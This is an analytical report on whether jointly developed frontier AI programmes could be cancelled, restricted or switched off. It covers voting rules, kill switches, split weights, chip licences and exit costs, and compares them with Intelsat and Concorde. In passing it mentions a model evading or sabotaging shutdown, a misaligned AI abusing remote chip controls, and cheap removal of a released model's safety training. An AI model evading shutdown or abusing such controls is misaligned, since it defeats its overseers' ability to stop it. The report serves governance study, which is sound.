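# Whether joint development of a frontier AI system by several countries makes it hard to oversee or shut down

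## What a joint frontier AI programme is, and three ways to stop one

A joint frontier AI programme is one in which two or more governments, with or without private firms, share the cost and control of developing a highly advanced AI system or a line of such systems. Researchers have drawn up plans for such programmes since at least 2023, usually modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; Airbus, the European aircraft maker; or Intelsat, the organisation through which governments ran a shared satellite network. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched a research laboratory that could grow into such a programme. The worry is that partners who have paid into a joint system, or who earn their living from it, will obstruct efforts to stop it when it needs to be stopped.

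The case for pooling starts from the concentration of computing power. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with their own AI talent and hardware, risk being cut off by somebody else's decision if they rely on American or Chinese systems, and risk falling behind in their economies and defences if they hold back from using them. Politicians now make much the same argument. At the Paris summit that launched the European laboratory, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete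 in AI race* (2026).

### The terms

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. This definition is relative, so people who need a clear cutoff use proxies. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) for one training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge of 2026 instead used size, asking companies for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Neither figure will stay suitable for long, which is a problem for any treaty that relies on such a number. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted their threshold to fall over time because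 better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation.

A programme is joint only if the governments share both the cost and the control. A ministry that buys licences from a foreign company shares neither, and a government that gives a company a grant shares the cost but usually leaves the decisions to the company.

Lock-in is a state in which a programme continues even though those in charge would not start it again today, because they would lose too much by stopping or because nobody has the power to stop it. A programme can last a long time without being locked in. If its partners would gladly start it again, it is simply successful, even if ending it would be painful. The test is also awkward to apply when several governments are in charge, since they may disagree about whether they would start the programme again, and a partner that wants to leave can be stuck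 in a programme that suits all the others.

### Cancelling, restricting and switching off

"Stopping" a programme can mean three different things, and the same programme can be easy to stop in one sense and hard to stop in another. Cancelling a programme means ending its development work for good. Restricting it means letting the work continue with limits on what the developers train, who may use the system, or what they may use it for. A pause in training that the partners intend to lift counts as a restriction. Switching a system off means stopping one that is already running, either temporarily or permanently.

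If a laboratory has built a model that has no users yet, a technician could switch the model off the same day with almost no loss. Cancelling the laboratory would mean dismissing staff, breaking contracts and causing a row between governments. If the model has instead spent five years in tax offices and hospitals across a dozen countries, the partners may find it very hard to switch it off but easy to cancel its successor, which nobody uses yet. In both cases, a minister who asks only whether the partners "can stop the programme" will get a misleading answer.

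If the developers release a model's weights (the parameter values set by training), anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The partners can still cancel the next model, but they can no longer switch off the released one, and any limit on its use becomes difficult to enforce. This matters particularly for the European projects, because their sponsors advertise openness.

This report examines institutional resistance to a shutdown, which can come from treasuries, ministries, contractors, staff and users. Other researchers study whether an AI model might itself evade or sabotage an attempt to shut it down. The two problems can occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, governments could fail to end a programme even if its model were perfectly obedient.

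### The claim

Several governments pay for a system that none of them could afford alone, and they commit to purchases years ahead to secure chips and builders. This spending creates parties who would lose if the system stopped: the treasuries that have already spent money, the suppliers with outstanding orders, the regions with the jobs and, later, the offices and firms that use the system every day. The governments that pay also want a say, and the founding agreement makes some of them veto players, which means that a decision cannot change without their agreement. A single owner could quickly decide to stop the system, but in a joint programme some of the parties who would lose can refuse, or can press a government with a veto to do so.

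Suppliers and users who stand to lose from a shutdown can lobby against it, but they cannot delay it unless a government refuses on their behalf, and a government with nothing at stake has little reason to refuse. The argument therefore needs both the lobby and the veto. Whether shared control makes the programme harder to stop also depends on what the veto covers. Shared control protects the programme if the agreement requires every partner's consent to stop the work. If it instead requires every partner's consent to continue, any one partner can end the programme, which makes it easier to stop than a private company's.

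### What people have proposed

The oldest and most drastic of these plans dates from 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues proposed giving a single institution, MAGIC, a world monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would support it under an international treaty, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions, and would share the benefits among themselves. They would ban training runs above the threshold everywhere else, order cloud-computing companies to block them, and control exports of the chips. The research would happen at one highly secure site, though the plan allows for a small network of laboratories instead.

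Hausenloy and colleagues wanted constant oversight of MAGIC's training runs, with the means to abort a run at signs of dangerous capabilities. If the consortium could not prove a model safe, it was to stop building and wait for new evidence. These are restrictions in the sense above, which the consortium would impose on itself. Cancelling MAGIC, by contrast, would leave every signatory with no lawful route to advanced AI and no share in the medical and scientific results the plan promises. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether a moratorium on development outside the consortium was politically feasible. Their proposal is best read today as the strictest version of an idea that later plans have softened.

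Airbus is an example of a different approach, in which a group of countries builds its own competitor to a dominant American industry. Abecassis and colleagues cite it, along with CERN, as a precedent for their Blueprint of November 2025, which 29 researchers and policy specialists signed. The Blueprint does not propose a world monopoly. The bridge powers would pool public computing capacity, researchers and data, share the cost of training, and use the resulting models at home. In return for their money, members would get collective governance and guaranteed access, meaning a promise that nobody will cut them off from the system. The partnership could begin on rented machines, but its designers want it to rely as little as possible on computing capacity that is in non-member states or has foreign owners.

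The Blueprint argues that no bridge power can manage alone, because costs are rising so quickly. In its calculations, between 2025 and 2028 the cost of the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Abecassis and colleagues stress that the expense goes well beyond building any one model, because staying competitive requires continuous research and ever-growing investment in infrastructure from the members. This may be the most important point in their plan for the question of lock-in. Partners who finish building a particle accelerator can then decide whether they want another, but a programme that chases a moving frontier has no finishing date unless the contract sets one.

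The Blueprint is too optimistic in places. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left home long ago and may not want to return. It also expected five European "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, to deliver more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU opened the call for tenders only in July 2026, and that construction is due to begin in 2027 and operation within 18 months of contracts being signed. On that schedule, much of the capacity would arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

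William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" puts the United States at the centre instead. He sets out the plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the people who do them now. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Later members, including large companies, could buy another 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that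 agree to stop training frontier models of their own. Votes would be proportional to equity, and major decisions would need a larger majority. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Private companies would build the system under contract.

The plan would give countries outside the project a share of the equity and cheap access, so that they have a reason not to race against it or steal from it. That may well be good policy for preventing a race, but it also gives many governments a financial interest in the project's survival. The note lists avoiding lock-in of major decisions as an aim, but places it last in a list ordered roughly from most to least important. In keeping with that aim, the draft treaty is interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. This leaves the terms open to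 revision but does not make the project easy to end.

MacAskill, by contrast, favours an international project partly because he thinks it would be easier to slow down. A company or country that pauses alone hands the lead to its rivals, but a project with a monopoly, or even a long lead, can pause without being overtaken. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and he would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for that control. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on similar reasoning. If they are right, joint development removes competition, the strongest outside pressure to continue, but adds internal pressure from the partners' own stakes in the project. Which matters more probably depends on the kind of stop. Competition is the main obstacle to a pause of a few months, which would leave the partners' jobs and contracts largely in place. Cancellation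 would threaten all of those at once, so the internal pressure should matter far more in that case. The benefit also depends on the monopoly, because a European competitor on the Airbus model would take on the partners' stakes and still face American and Chinese rivals.

MacAskill is tentative about all this. He calls the specifics almost certainly wrong and does not plan to pursue the work further. He also mentions an "Airbus for AGI", but as a threat America's allies could make to win a place in the larger project.

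Nobody knows how large any of these programmes would have to be. MacAskill says that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The Blueprint's projection stops at 2028, but if its growth rate held for two more years, the figure for 2030 would be under $40 billion, less than a twentieth of his. The gap matters because the first half of the claim is about money. Finance ministries could write off a programme that cost its members a few billion a year, though with some embarrassment, whereas whole industries would have organised themselves around one that spent a trillion dollars on a single run.

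### What exists so far

The closest thing to a working joint programme is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which has barely begun. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a French presidency press release, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiators, alongside the European Commission. They intend to create an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities.

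According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the participating states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form through which EU members can run digital projects together. The consortium would pool the states' computing capacity and own the laboratory, which would be a non-profit European company. The laboratory would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, so the governments would leave the daily scientific choices to its staff. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs is to help choose the laboratory's management and first research topics. Other states may join later.

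The Élysée puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Private founding partners, including the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group Schwarz, have pledged €800 million of it over five years in a mix of cash, computing time and engineering help. According to Libnanews, the announcement does not include a breakdown by company or the amount of cash the laboratory will receive.

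The governments would mainly contribute computing time, amounting to 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The Élysée describes this contribution as planned, but Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the states are still analysing whether they can provide it, and Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's exact commitment has yet to be decided.

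A hundred million hours a year is about 11,400 processors running continuously, a little under half of the 24,000 that Abecassis and colleagues count in Jupiter, a single public supercomputer in Germany. Even with help in kind counted at full value, the private pledge comes to €160 million a year, less than a tenth of the Blueprint's estimate for the cost of one leading training run in 2027. The total number of hours may also overstate what researchers can do with them, since a large training run needs thousands of processors in one place at the same time, and the states have not named the sites.

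Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models, which is premature. The founders plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027, and before then they have to create both legal entities, appoint a management and reserve the computing time. They talk of going beyond today's language models to work on simulation, new learning methods and models that predict how physical scenes unfold. EFAI has no system to switch off yet, and cancelling it today would cause little more than some embarrassment. The founders also have yet to settle the licences under which they will publish results and models, which will determine whether anyone could later withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

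The other European candidate is further along but less joint. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner of its Grand Challenge. Pala reports that EUROPA is to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. The model was still a plan at the time of the award. This arrangement looks more like public sponsorship of a company-led project than shared control by several governments.

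Neither project, then, is an example of governments that have built a frontier system together. We don't know whether one exists elsewhere, since a classified programme would be kept secret. For now, anyone who argues that joint AI programmes become impossible to stop has to reason from joint programmes in other fields.

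## Working out who can stop the system

Some of that reasoning doesn't depend on history. Anyone with a programme's founding agreement can work out how likely the partners are to stop it, given how many of them want to, and the answer changes enormously with the voting rule. Stopping it also requires somebody who is physically able to turn the machines off.

### Veto players and the default

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, explains why veto players make a policy hard to change. He treats policies as points on a graph, using an example with the size of the defence budget on one axis and the size of the social security budget on the other. Each player has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. A player will therefore accept a change only if the new policy falls inside a circle centred on that point, with the current policy on its edge. When several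 players must all agree, the new policy has to fall where all their circles overlap, an area Tsebelis calls the winset of the status quo. Each extra veto player adds another circle, which can shrink the overlap or leave it the same but can never enlarge it, so adding veto players never makes a policy easier to change.

The distance between the players' positions matters as well as their number. A newcomer who wants roughly what the others want has almost the same circle, so the overlap barely changes, while one outlier can eliminate it. Ten like-minded governments could find it easier to agree on a halt than three that distrust each other. Tsebelis also points out that when the overlap is small, any change the players agree on will be small too. Partners who could never agree to cancel an AI programme might therefore still agree to restrict it, for example by delaying the next training run,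 because those with the most to lose would give up less.

There may be more veto players than partner governments. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) separates players created by a constitution, such as the American president and the two houses of Congress, from those created by politics, such as the parties in a coalition government. A partner country governed by a three-party coalition may need all three parties to agree before its minister can vote for a halt. Who writes the proposals also matters, since a player who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers to the others has a lot of influence over the result. If only the laboratory's management can propose a halt, a majority that wants one may never get to vote on it.

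Tsebelis argues in the same book that bureaucrats and judges become more independent when politicians cannot change the law. Something similar seems likely in a joint programme. If the governments deadlock, the managers will keep following their last instructions and decide for themselves whatever those instructions leave open.

This argument assumes that the current policy continues if the players fail to agree. That is usually true of legislation, but Tsebelis remarks in the 1995 article that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". The difference matters for an AI programme because vetoes protect the training only if it continues by default. If a sunset clause ends the programme's mandate at intervals unless the partners vote to renew it, a partner with a veto can stop the training by blocking renewal. Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is good,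 since whether people want a policy to be hard to change depends on whether they like it.

Governments have reversed a default before. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions under a "snapback" rule. If a party to the deal reported violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to extend the relief, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. The negotiators chose this rule so that no permanent member could veto the sanctions' return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it in 2025. Extending the relief required nine of the Council's fifteen votes, but only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, according to Associated Press' *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran ‘snapback’ sanctions ahead of deadline*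 (2025). The sanctions returned less than a month later, although Russia or China could have blocked them alone under the Council's ordinary rules.

Russia rejected this outcome. Its ambassador argued that the three European countries had no right to use the mechanism because they had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, UN News (2025) reports. Because the default had been reversed, the dispute was now about whether anyone had validly triggered the sanctions rather than whether to impose them. Partners in an AI programme should expect a similar dispute if one of them triggers an automatic halt, and their agreement would need a rule for who settles it.

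The World Trade Organization is a less dramatic example. Under the trade regime it replaced, a country that lost a dispute could block the panel's ruling. Now a ruling takes effect unless someone appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it, a rule that *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* calls "negative consensus". Rejection is very unlikely, because the country that won would have to agree to it.

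### Nine voters under five rules

Suppose that a programme has nine partners, and that each of them independently favours a halt with probability 0.6. That figure is only for illustration, since nobody has measured how willing governments would be. The chance that at least *k* of *n* partners favour a halt, when each does so with probability *p*, is given by the binomial formula:

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

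Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* partners out of *n*. For example, there are 84 ways to pick six out of nine. Each particular group of six supporters and three opponents has a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4³, or about 0.003, so the chance of exactly six supporters is about 25%. Adding the chances of seven, eight and nine supporters gives a 48% chance of at least six.

The middle column below gives the result under five rules. The last column gives the result when partners' views are correlated, a case I discuss afterwards.

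| Rule | Chance of a halt, independent views | Chance of a halt, shared view half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must agree to halt | 1% | 31% |
| Six must agree to halt | 48% | 54% |
| Five must agree to halt | 73% | 67% |
| Six must agree to continue | 90% | 75% |
| Any one partner can order a halt | over 99.9% | 80% |

Both six-vote rules require a two-thirds majority of the same voters, but the programme stops about half the time if halting needs the six votes and 90% of the time if continuing needs them. In the second case, four partners who favour a halt can block the programme's renewal.

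A single government with the same inclination would stop its own programme 60% of the time. With these numbers, shared control makes the programme harder to stop only if a halt needs six votes or more. If five votes are enough, the joint programme is easier to stop than a national one. That depends on most partners leaning towards a halt, because majority voting amplifies whichever opinion is more common. If each partner had only a 30% chance of favouring a halt, the five-vote rule would stop the programme 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single government.

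The least realistic assumption is that the partners decide independently. Real partners would read the same safety tests and talk to each other before voting. If they always agreed, they would behave like a single government, and every rule would give 60%. The last column of the table assumes that the partners share one view half of the time and decide separately the other half. This correlation moves every figure towards 60%, raising the figure for the unanimity rule most and lowering the figures for the rules that favour stopping. This suggests that the voting rule would matter little in an obvious emergency, when everyone would want to stop, but much more when the evidence is ambiguous and each partner reads it in the light of its own interests.

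Those interests can also split the partners. Suppose three of the nine host the main suppliers and will never vote for a halt, while each of the other six still favours one with probability 0.6. If halting needs six votes, all six must agree, and the chance of a halt falls from 48% to under 5%. If continuing needs six votes, the chance of a halt is still 54%. A small group with jobs to protect can therefore almost guarantee that the programme survives under the first rule, but can only improve its odds under the second.

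### MacAskill's voting rules

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the American-led project described earlier, also has nine founding members. Under the rules in his Forethought note, ordinary decisions need a simple majority and major decisions need two-thirds. The United States has 52% of the votes and the other founders have 15%, so the United States can make ordinary decisions alone but not major ones.

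The major decisions listed in the draft treaty include choosing the company that builds the system, setting limits on the values trained into it, deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights, amending the treaty and enforcing the project's agreements. Halting a model that is already deployed is not on the list, so on a plain reading it is an ordinary decision. The United States could order a halt on its own, and the other members could not force one even if they all voted for it. Under these voting rules, the model would be as easy to switch off as a purely American one.

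Restarting the system might be harder than stopping it, since putting a model back into service is arguably a decision about when to deploy. Cancelling the whole project would also be harder. The draft has no procedure for winding it up, so cancellation would presumably require a treaty amendment, which needs two-thirds of the votes. Members need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ floating-point operations outside it, so by default those training runs don't go ahead. But a model that the project has already deployed can stay in use without further approval.

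An opponent of a halt could argue that it counts as a major decision. MacAskill's main text describes "deployment decisions" as major, which could cover withdrawing a model as well as releasing it. A halt imposed for a breach of the project's own safety policy could also count as enforcement, which is on the draft treaty's list of major decisions. If a halt is a major decision, it would be harder to pass under the main text, which requires a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, than under the treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

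Under the main text, a halt would need the support of the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. If each founder independently has a 60% chance of favouring a halt, the chance of getting one is at most 36%, and lower if later members withhold the extra votes needed to reach two-thirds. Any four founders could block a halt, and if the eight smaller founders divided their 15% of the votes evenly, four of them could do so with only 7.5%.

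Under the treaty text, the answer depends on whether unsold and non-voting shares count towards the total when a two-thirds majority is calculated, which MacAskill leaves open. The project sells its shares in stages, and companies may buy them but may not vote. At first, only the founders hold shares, amounting to 67% of the eventual total. If two-thirds means two-thirds of that eventual total, the founders reach it only by voting unanimously, and the chance of a halt is 1% (again assuming an even split). If it means two-thirds of the votes that currently exist, the United States has 78% and can decide alone, so the chance is 60%. The ambiguity could still matter after every share has been sold. If companies bought the full 23% set aside for later members and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, just enough to take major decisions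 by itself.

Requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders would close that gap, but the treaty text doesn't include this requirement. The omission may be just an oversight in a working note, and people negotiating a real agreement would presumably notice it. It still shows how much can depend on a clause that seems administrative.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in the original Intelsat and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, so they required the support of at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together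 held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not block it forever. The lower threshold was meant to keep the programme moving after a deadlock. A similar rule could make it easier to stop an AI system if a deadlock lowered the number of votes needed for a halt.

In practice, Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, which suggests that they usually bargained until everyone could accept the result. The percentages in this section are therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting what governments would do. The original voting weights also changed. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Someone assessing a new programme should check how its voting weights can change as well as what they are at the start.

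### Off switches and split weights

MacAskill's plan puts half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. He wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to the off switches, to protect against the United States seizing the system once the project has created AGI. But if each leader could use the switches alone, a government with 2% of the votes could stop machines that everybody else wanted to keep running. MacAskill does not say whether a leader could act alone, and the draft treaty has no clause about the switches.

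The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, admits in a footnote that the United States might not accept this. It suggests a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. A partner with 5% of the chips could then make a costly protest by destroying them, but the other 95% would keep working.

Who can stop the system also depends on where its data centres are. The government of the host country can cut off a data centre's electricity or send in the police, whatever the agreement says. It can also keep foreigners from reaching the off switch. A partner can therefore use its right to stop machines in another country only if the host cooperates or the partner has a remote connection that the host cannot disable.

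The plan's other safeguard, if technically feasible, is to encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing as a possible method. In its simplest case, two holders each receive one point on a straight line, and the secret is the height at which that line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The two points together determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Curves that take more points to determine can be used for larger groups, such as six founders out of nine.

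If decryption requires six of the nine founders, any four can keep the model locked by refusing. This is the same rule as requiring six partners to agree to continue, which gave a 90% chance of stopping, but here it applies only at decryption. Once the machines have loaded the weights and started running, the founders have nothing left to withhold, so split weights give them very little power to stop the model unless the operators must regularly shut it down and ask for the keys again.

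*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses two ways to build such a requirement into the chips. In one, several parties share a "start switch", and the chips run a large job only after all of them have signed it cryptographically. The paper compares this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that can be opened only by several authorised people together. In the other, each chip carries a digital licence that a regulator must renew periodically, and the chip slows down or stops working when the licence expires. Only the licence changes the default for a system that is already running, because the regulator can stop the system by not renewing it.

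Both ideas carry risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that a shared start switch could give enormous power to each party with a veto. Attackers or a misaligned AI system could abuse a mechanism that disables chips remotely. The parties would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but some of those details could be commercially sensitive. This problem is partly about what outside inspectors are allowed to see.

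Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the technical teams working with a model would see new dangers before anyone else. She recommends that both staff and leadership be able to trigger an emergency pause. She also wants formal checkpoints at which work stops unless the developers can make an affirmative safety case, meaning a documented argument that the next stage is safe enough. She wrote this for a project run by the United States alone. The case for letting staff trigger a pause seems stronger in a joint project, because consulting nine governments will take longer than consulting one.

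### One key or several

Giving every partner its own off switch makes a necessary halt almost certain, but it also makes unnecessary ones more likely. A partner might misread a test result or use the threat of a shutdown in an unrelated trade dispute. Suppose each of the nine partners has a 2% chance per year of wrongly ordering a halt. The chance of at least one wrongful halt is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, in a single year and 84% over ten years. Few governments would build public services on a system so likely to be wrongly shut down.

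If two partners must turn their keys, one partner's mistake can no longer stop the system. We can therefore subtract the chance that exactly one partner errs, which is 9 × 0.02 × 0.98⁸, or about 15.3%. That leaves about a 1.3% chance of a mistaken shutdown each year. This figure is a slight overestimate, because it counts two mistakes made months apart as if they had coincided.

The price of a second key depends on how many partners would recognise a real danger and be willing to act on it:

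| Keys needed | Wrongful halt in a year | Halt in a real danger, each partner acts with probability 0.6 | Halt in a real danger, each partner acts with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| Two | 1.3% | 99.6% | 56% |
| Three | 0.06% | 97% | 26% |
| Six | almost none | 48% | 0.3% |

When most partners can see the danger, requiring a second key hardly lowers the chance of a needed halt and prevents more than 90% of wrongful ones. When only one in five partners would act, perhaps because the evidence is new and disputed, the second key cuts the chance of a needed halt from 87% to 56%. Two keys still look like the best choice in most of this range, but anyone who mainly fears a danger that few people will recognise in time can reasonably argue for one.

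These figures also assume that partners make mistakes independently. A faulty test that alarmed all nine governments at once would trigger a mistaken shutdown under a two-key rule as easily as under a one-key rule. The partners could reduce that risk by having separate teams check the evidence before they act, though this would cause some delay.

The right number of keys also depends on how much harm a wrongful halt would do. Stopping a training run for a day wastes some computing time, but stopping a model that runs hospital admissions could hurt people. Partners may therefore reasonably want more keys for a deployed system than for one still in development. The trouble is that they may also want more keys simply because they have come to depend on the system.

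### Copies outside the switch

Partners may not accept the arrangement I have assumed so far, in which the model runs only in the programme's own data centres. A government that worries about losing access has good reason to ask for its own copy of the weights, which it could run at home whatever happened to the programme. Sastry and colleagues note that trained models are easy to share and that running one takes less computing power than training it. Controls on a few very large data centres would therefore miss many of the places where a copy could run.

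Once members hold copies, a complete shutdown requires every one of them to switch off its own. If all nine partners have a copy and each would give it up with probability 0.6, the chance that they all do so is 1%, which is the unanimity figure from the first table. If only three members hold copies, the chance is 22%. These figures apply even if the founding agreement allows any single partner to order a halt, because some members may keep the model running despite a valid order.

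Copies can also be modified after they leave the programme. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, with one GPU and $200. A member that kept its copy after a shutdown could do the same, and the programme could no longer update that copy to fix a fault.

How much an incomplete shutdown achieves depends on the kind of danger. Closing the main data centres would remove most of the harm that comes from running a model on a huge scale, because few members could replace them. It would do much less to prevent harm from what one user could learn from a single copy, such as how to make a pathogen.

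Splitting the weights avoids this problem as long as nobody keeps a decrypted copy, but splitting them can't stop an operator from secretly saving one while the model is running. If nine founders each hold a share and decryption takes six, four of them could make a shutdown permanent by destroying their shares, because the remaining five would be too few to decrypt the weights. But six founders who objected to a halt could combine their shares and run the model somewhere else.

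### What is ready in 2026

In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through modified chips "highly speculative" and presented it as a direction for research. The field has advanced since then, but people who want such controls still do not claim to have them. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "we're not there yet", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He was referring to the technical, legal and institutional ability to impose strict limits on frontier AI in general, which is broader than the ability to shut down one programme.

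A joint programme that owns its data centres can settle this more easily. Its operators can already cut the power, and its lawyers can already write down who may order them to. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key among several holders, so founders could already protect stored weights this way. Controlling machines held by a partner is still an unsolved problem. The chips would have to run or stop according to the agreed vote, even against the wishes of the government that controls the building, and the weights would have to stay secret from the people operating the machines. No joint frontier programme is publicly known to exist, so nobody has tested either under real conditions. For now, a government that wants to be sure it can stop a shared model should insist on data centres it can physically reach and on its partners not holding complete copies of the weights.

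## Working out what it costs a partner to leave

A government that is outvoted on a halt and cannot shut the system down itself can still leave the programme and take its money, staff and chips with it. The other partners may carry on, but losing a large contributor can force a programme to shrink. A partner that could plausibly leave therefore has more influence over the others' decisions. How plausible that is depends on what it would lose by leaving.

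### The calculation

The money a partner has already spent should not count. It is gone whether the partner stays or leaves, which is why economists call it a sunk cost. What matters is how much the partner would still have to pay if it stayed (*C*), the benefit it expects from staying (*B*), and what leaving would cost it (*L*). That last amount includes exit liability, meaning whatever the partner must pay for leaving early, and any other losses that leaving would cause. The partner should stay if

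*C* − *B* < *L*

Suppose a partner owes €4 billion over the next four years and now expects only €2.5 billion of benefit, so it would lose €1.5 billion by staying. If it must pay the full €4 billion even after leaving, it stays, because losing €1.5 billion is better than losing €4 billion. If the agreement caps a departing partner's liability at one year's contribution, €1 billion, it leaves.

A partner that owes its whole remaining contribution whether it stays or leaves (*L* = *C*) saves nothing by leaving, so it will stay as long as it expects any benefit at all. An exit clause with these terms can keep governments in a programme that they expect to return only one cent per euro.

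Losing access to models is also a cost of leaving, but it is easy to count twice. Access to models the programme has yet to build is already part of *B*. If leaving would cut off a model the partner uses today, that loss belongs in *L*. If replacing that model would cost the partner €0.8 billion, leaving costs €1.8 billion even with the cap, and the partner stays after all. Capping the liability therefore doesn't guarantee that a partner can afford to leave.

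The answer also changes over time, even if nobody changes their view of the programme. After one year the partner owes €3 billion. If it still expects €2.5 billion of benefit, staying loses it only €0.5 billion, so it stays despite the cap. After two years, finishing the programme is profitable, though the partner may regret having joined. On these numbers, the cap makes leaving the better choice only during the first six months.

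That assumes the remaining bill shrinks as the partner pays it. Expensive technology projects often run over budget, and an overrun should make leaving more attractive unless the exit liability grows along with the bill.

### Leaving alone or stopping together

Much of what a partner owes when it leaves is compensation for the others, who would otherwise have to cover its share. If all the partners stop at once, nobody needs that compensation, and they only have to pay contractors to wind up the work.

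Suppose two partners each owe €4 billion, expect €2.5 billion of benefit, and would each pay €0.5 billion to close down the contracts if they cancelled together. Both would rather cancel, because continuing would cost each of them a net €1.5 billion. But either one would owe €4 billion if it left alone. If each government believes that the other still wants the system, both may keep paying for something neither wants. Asking is also risky, because the first government to admit doubts may appear to be preparing to break the agreement.

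The partners can sometimes agree to cancel even when only one of them wants to stop. Suppose the second partner expects €4.2 billion of benefit, so continuing gains it €0.2 billion. To agree to cancel, it would need at least €0.7 billion to cover the €0.5 billion closing cost and the gain it gives up. The first partner saves €1 billion by cancelling, so any payment between €0.7 billion and €1 billion leaves both better off. This only works if the governments care mainly about money, which is often not the case.

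### Concorde

Britain and France spent a decade in this position over Concorde, their supersonic airliner. The treaty, published as the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has seven short articles. The governments agreed to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, and set up a committee of officials to supervise progress and propose measures to ensure that the programme went ahead. None of the articles covers withdrawal, limits spending or sets a date for reconsidering the programme.

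The commitment had grown quickly during drafting. In July 1962 the draft covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and the version the governments signed on 29 November covered producing one as well. Owen (2002) gives this account in *Concorde*, which also records a 1998 seminar where ministers and officials recalled the project.

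Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer and one of the witnesses, said colleagues had told her that they warned at the time how extraordinary it was to have no termination clause. They were told the omission was deliberate, because "the French would usually back out". Christopher Benjamin, a civil servant on the project, remembered a gentler explanation from Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, which was that you couldn't begin something this big with the French by assuming you would stop. Benjamin searched the files and found no record of the reason, so both explanations rest on memory. If the first is right, Britain left out the clause to stop France from leaving, but within two years wanted to leave itself.

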